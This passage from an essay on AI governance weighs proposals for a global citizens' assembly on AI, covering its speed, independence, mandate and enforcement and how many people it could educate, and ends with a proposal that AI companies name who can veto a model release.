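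Speed is a bigger problem, since a company may decide on a release within days of the last test. Landemore had addressed this in August, a month before the essay with Tang, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She wrote that with a few years to spare she would begin with meetings in as many countries as possible and build up to a global assembly, but that there might not be that much time. She therefore proposed three stages. First, chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and produce a draft constitution within months. Second, people would test the draft in live online discussions. Third, local and national assemblies would meet, followed by a global assembly that would ratify, amend or replace the result.

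The first stage is the quickest but the least independent, because companies would use their own models to ask the public how to govern the companies and their models. Landemore concedes much of this. She cites an investigation of 25 models by *The Economist*, which found that the models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. She suggests that several models could check each other's work, though a handful of companies would still control them all. In September, she and Tang wanted an assembly independent of those companies, which the first stage cannot provide.

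Another reply, from the practitioner's essay *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, is that a trained panel can meet again at short notice. Even so, the assembly would do better to make its rules before a crisis. If it had already decided that nobody may release a model while dangerous behaviour remains unexplained, the company with ambiguous test results would not have to wait for the assembly to meet.

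The assembly would also need a mandate. Landemore wants governments and the United Nations to give it official standing, public money and a promise to act on the results, with the United Nations convening the final assembly. It would be hard to keep the assembly independent of national governments, which could withhold all three. In Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026), a reporter who attended a citizens' assembly on waste in Brussels notes that such bodies depend on political institutions for money and legitimacy, and that elected politicians usually decide whether to adopt their proposals. Most of the supporters she interviewed were content with that because they wanted to give citizens a stronger voice, not replace parliaments, but a global assembly has no parliament to advise.

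The relational argument gives the assembly some standing. A fair lottery treats a nurse in Nairobi and an executive in San Francisco as equals, which the affected companies and the American Congress do not. But an equal chance of being chosen is not a vote, and people who aren't chosen cannot dismiss the members. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers pay too much attention to panels chosen by lot and too little to the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Parties, unions and campaign groups would outlast an assembly and could check whether anyone had carried out its decision.

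Landemore compares the enforcement of the global constitution to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court enforces the declaration, but governments and campaigners invoke it, and states that break it suffer some damage to their reputation. She admits that many signatories violate it daily. She adds that those who refused to take part in the global constitution could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals for chips. Losing the chip deals could hurt them badly, but the states that control the supply of chips would have to impose that penalty on their own companies. A norm that takes decades to gain influence is also poorly suited to a technology that she thinks may not leave us a few years.

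If the race is a stag hunt, weak enforcement matters less, because companies that trust each other will want to keep the agreement. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, the assembly needs sanctions it does not have.

Other proposals would give citizens influence through a power that already exists. Frazier would require companies to adopt one of the council's constitutions in order to receive federal contracts. Companies could decline, but few would want to. The dispute over Claude suggests that a government might use that condition for its own ends. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas once suggested that an assembly drawn from the whole world should join or replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board. The assembly would then have had legal authority over a company, although OpenAI's directors found in November 2023 that such authority can be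 of little use without the support of the staff.

### How many people an assembly can educate

Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe a global assembly as an institution that "activates and educates millions of people." Its members could be only a tiny part of those millions. If the world has 6 billion adults and a new assembly of 300 meets every year, a given adult has a 1 in 20 million chance of serving in a given year, and about a 1 in 330,000 chance over 60 years of adult life.

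The table repeats the calculation for smaller populations. The last column shows how many assemblies of 300 would have to meet each year for every adult to serve once in 60 years.

| Population | Adults (assumed) | Chance of serving in one year | Chance over 60 years | Assemblies needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 6 billion | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 330,000 | 330,000 |
| Large country | 250 million | 1 in 830,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 14,000 |
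| City | 1 million | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 56 | 56 |

According to DemocracyNext's *AI Governance*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies for public decisions worldwide by November 2021. Assuming a generous 300 members each, they would have involved 180,000 people, or about one in 33,000 adults.

Patel and Wilson could answer that an assembly also educates people who follow it from outside. Supporters quoted by Internazionale similarly claim that people feel heard when a friend, neighbour or colleague takes part. That may be true in a city, but if each of the 300 members of a global assembly told 100 people about it, only 30,000 people would hear about it from a member. Reaching millions would require newspapers and television, and John Stuart Mill argued that people learn from having to decide, not from reading about others' decisions.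 The experiments on workplaces and deliberation measured effects on participants, so they provide no evidence about spectators.

Technology could increase the number of participants. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that AI tools processed the views of more than 100,000 people for the British government's consultation before its 2023 AI summit, but that is only one adult in 60,000 worldwide. The first stage of Landemore's plan might reach a billion people, or one adult in six. That would solve the problem of too few participants, but those people would spend a few minutes with a chatbot and never have to persuade anyone who disagreed. Her second stage includes real discussion, but the largest precedent she cites, a Meta forum on harassment in virtual reality, had about 6,500 participants in 32 countries.

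Local assemblies come closest to providing the training Mill hoped for. A city that held one a month on different public questions would give each adult about a one in five chance of serving at some point. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public deliberation in international AI governance, calls for community assemblies as well as a global one. But a community assembly has little power over a frontier developer, which weakens the training. The global assembly might have more influence, but almost nobody would ever serve on it.

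These objections apply only to the claim that such an assembly educates the public, not to using one to decide how much risk is acceptable. A sample of 300 people can represent a very large population reasonably well, as an opinion poll can, provided those chosen agree to come.

### Naming who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for something much more modest than a global assembly. They want AI companies to name who can reject a decision, and to make sure that person's pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going ahead. A company could do this quickly, without a treaty, a lottery or an agreement about redactions.

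The request is useful partly because it is hard to answer vaguely. A company can describe its evaluators, committees and published principles at length without revealing whether anybody could have stopped its last release. If only the chief executive could have, the public would learn more from that fact than from a long safety report. The company would also have to say who could have refused at the earlier steps that made the release likely.

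Naming the person who can refuse is not enough, because the company could pick someone loyal or replace anyone who refused too often. The proposal therefore works best where the power to refuse has some outside support. The safety committee of OpenAI's non-profit already has such support from the two attorneys general. The evaluators have the evidence the committee would need to use its power, so it matters a good deal whether Apollo's team may call the committee's chairman without asking OpenAI first.
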